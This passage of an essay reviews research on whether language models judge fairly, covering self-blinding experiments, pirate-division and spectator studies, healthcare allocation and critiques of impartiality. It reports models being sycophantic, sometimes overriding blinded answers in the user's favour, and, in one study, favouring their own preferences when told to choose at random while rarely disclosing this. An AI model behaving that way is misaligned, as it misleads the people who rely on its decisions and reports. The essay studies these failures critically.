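A further test reverses a familiar situation, making a historically dominant group the poorest and giving a historically marginalised one most of the wealth. Neuman expects a Rawlsian model to help whoever is worst off now. But a model might favour the marginalised group to compensate for past wrongs, which isn't obviously prejudice. The researcher should therefore say how each group became rich or poor.

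Comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions would help separate universalism learned during fine-tuning from whatever the models learned earlier. Neuman promises this comparison in the abstract but does not report it, so the view from everywhere remains a hypothesis.

### Telling a model to forget

A model may have to disregard facts in its prompt, even if it has no identity of its own to forget. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can do this. They wrote 65 scenarios about decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. For each version, they compared the model's log odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" with its log odds for the same scenario without race and gender.

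GPT-4.1's answers differed by 3.85 on average from its blinded answers, which it gave without knowing race and gender. The difference rose to 4.64 when the researchers told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known them. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with differences of 1.34, 2.49 and 5.46. These instructions reduced some of the average gaps between groups, but they moved both models' answers further from their blinded answers.

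Christian and Mazor's solution was to let a model send a censored version of the question to a fresh copy of itself, so that the copy couldn't use the removed information. But the models sometimes left clues in the question. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its requests, so a developer might prefer separate software for the censoring.

The same method could help with Omar's loan. A fresh copy of the model could be told that two brothers disagree about a loan, but not which of them is asking. Christian and Mazor found that models were much less sycophantic when they saw a blinded copy's answer, although they sometimes overrode it in the user's favour.

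Somebody still has to decide which facts to hide from the model. It probably shouldn't be told Blessing's race, but it couldn't judge how much the bus matters to her without knowing that she works nights. Rawls can hide all such facts because his chooser selects principles for a whole society, whereas a council deciding about one bus needs many of them.

### Spectators who disagree

A model with no stake in a decision is more like Smith's spectator than Rawls's chooser, who has a stake but doesn't know what it is. But a prompt can give a model a stake. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. Depending on the version, the model was asked whether its share was acceptable or whether it would swap with another pirate. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people in the same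 situations.

The models had stricter standards of fairness than people. Unlike people, they almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense. They may have been playing a greedy pirate, but the general differences from people also appeared when the characters were siblings or refugees. So a model that is impartial as an adviser may not stay impartial when it negotiates for someone.

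People with no stake in a decision can still disagree about what is fair, even when they know the same facts. In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022), spectators decided how to divide $5 between two workers who had competed at turning words into code. Some combination of luck and performance had determined the winner. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) treats spectators in this kind of experiment as following different ideals of fairness. An egalitarian would give each worker $2.50, a libertarian would let the winner keep everything, and someone who rewards merit would let a faster worker keep the money but split it if the result had been pure luck.

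Models in a similar role also show tendencies of their own. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) let a model pay to punish someone who had divided $30 between himself and another player. DeepSeek-v3 frequently punished unequal divisions regardless of their details, while people's responses varied a great deal.

A model may try to stay neutral by refusing to choose. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models to allocate healthcare between patients in a case about responsibility for illness. The models chose at random in 82.6% of trials, whereas 67.6% of people chose Patient A. The models also considered allocating care by patients' behaviour much more unfair than people did. Choosing at random therefore wasn't neutral, since it fitted a moral view that most of the people didn't share. That view may well be better, but the model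 should defend it openly instead of presenting random choice as a way to avoid the question.

A lottery run by a model may not be random, either. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when models were supposed to choose an activity at random, they often favoured activities they preferred and rarely disclosed this. A hospital that wants a lottery should therefore use a random number generator.

### Whether impartiality hides a point of view

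Suppose a council cancels any bus that carries fewer than 12 passengers. The rule mentions no group and applies to every route, but it favours people who travel at busy times, such as nine in the morning. In 1990 the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that ideals of impartiality can let a dominant group present its standpoint as universal. The philosopher Charles Mills added that a theory that starts by assuming that citizens are free and equal may fail to recognise institutions built on racial domination.

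Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, make a similar objection to Neuman. They argue that a model's answers always reflect a particular position, because developers choose its training data, particular people rate its answers, and a company writes its specification and prompt. For example, a filter meant to remove harmful text from one collection of training data also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. A model trained on the remaining text would have less information about these people's lives, even if its answers sounded even-handed. They describe Neuman's "everywhere" as "a somewhere that has forgotten its address". The differences between Chinese and US models under the veil-of-ignorance procedure support their argument.

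Neuman accepts much of this, writing that affluent, well-connected people produce more of the text that models learn from, and that affected people must be able to correct a model and challenge how it weighs their interests. Young's objection still gives a reason to pursue impartiality, because the problem with the passenger rule is that it favours daytime workers while seeming to favour nobody. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter on justice, defends the veil in a similar way, arguing that although the veil alone ignores too much of the real world, people's own concerns bias their thinking about justice, and considering other points of view can help.

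Murray-Rust and colleagues want developers to state a model's position openly so that people can challenge it. That would be better than pretending the model has none, but an openly stated position can still be unfair. For example, if a council announced that it puts daytime workers first, Blessing would still have to walk.

Neuman's reversal test could help expose a hidden standpoint like this one. A developer could describe to the model a town where most people work at night and the nine o'clock bus is nearly empty. If the model would keep that bus for the few daytime workers but cancel Blessing's, it isn't applying the passenger rule impartially. If it would cancel both, it is at least consistent, though Blessing can still argue that the council shouldn't decide by counting passengers.
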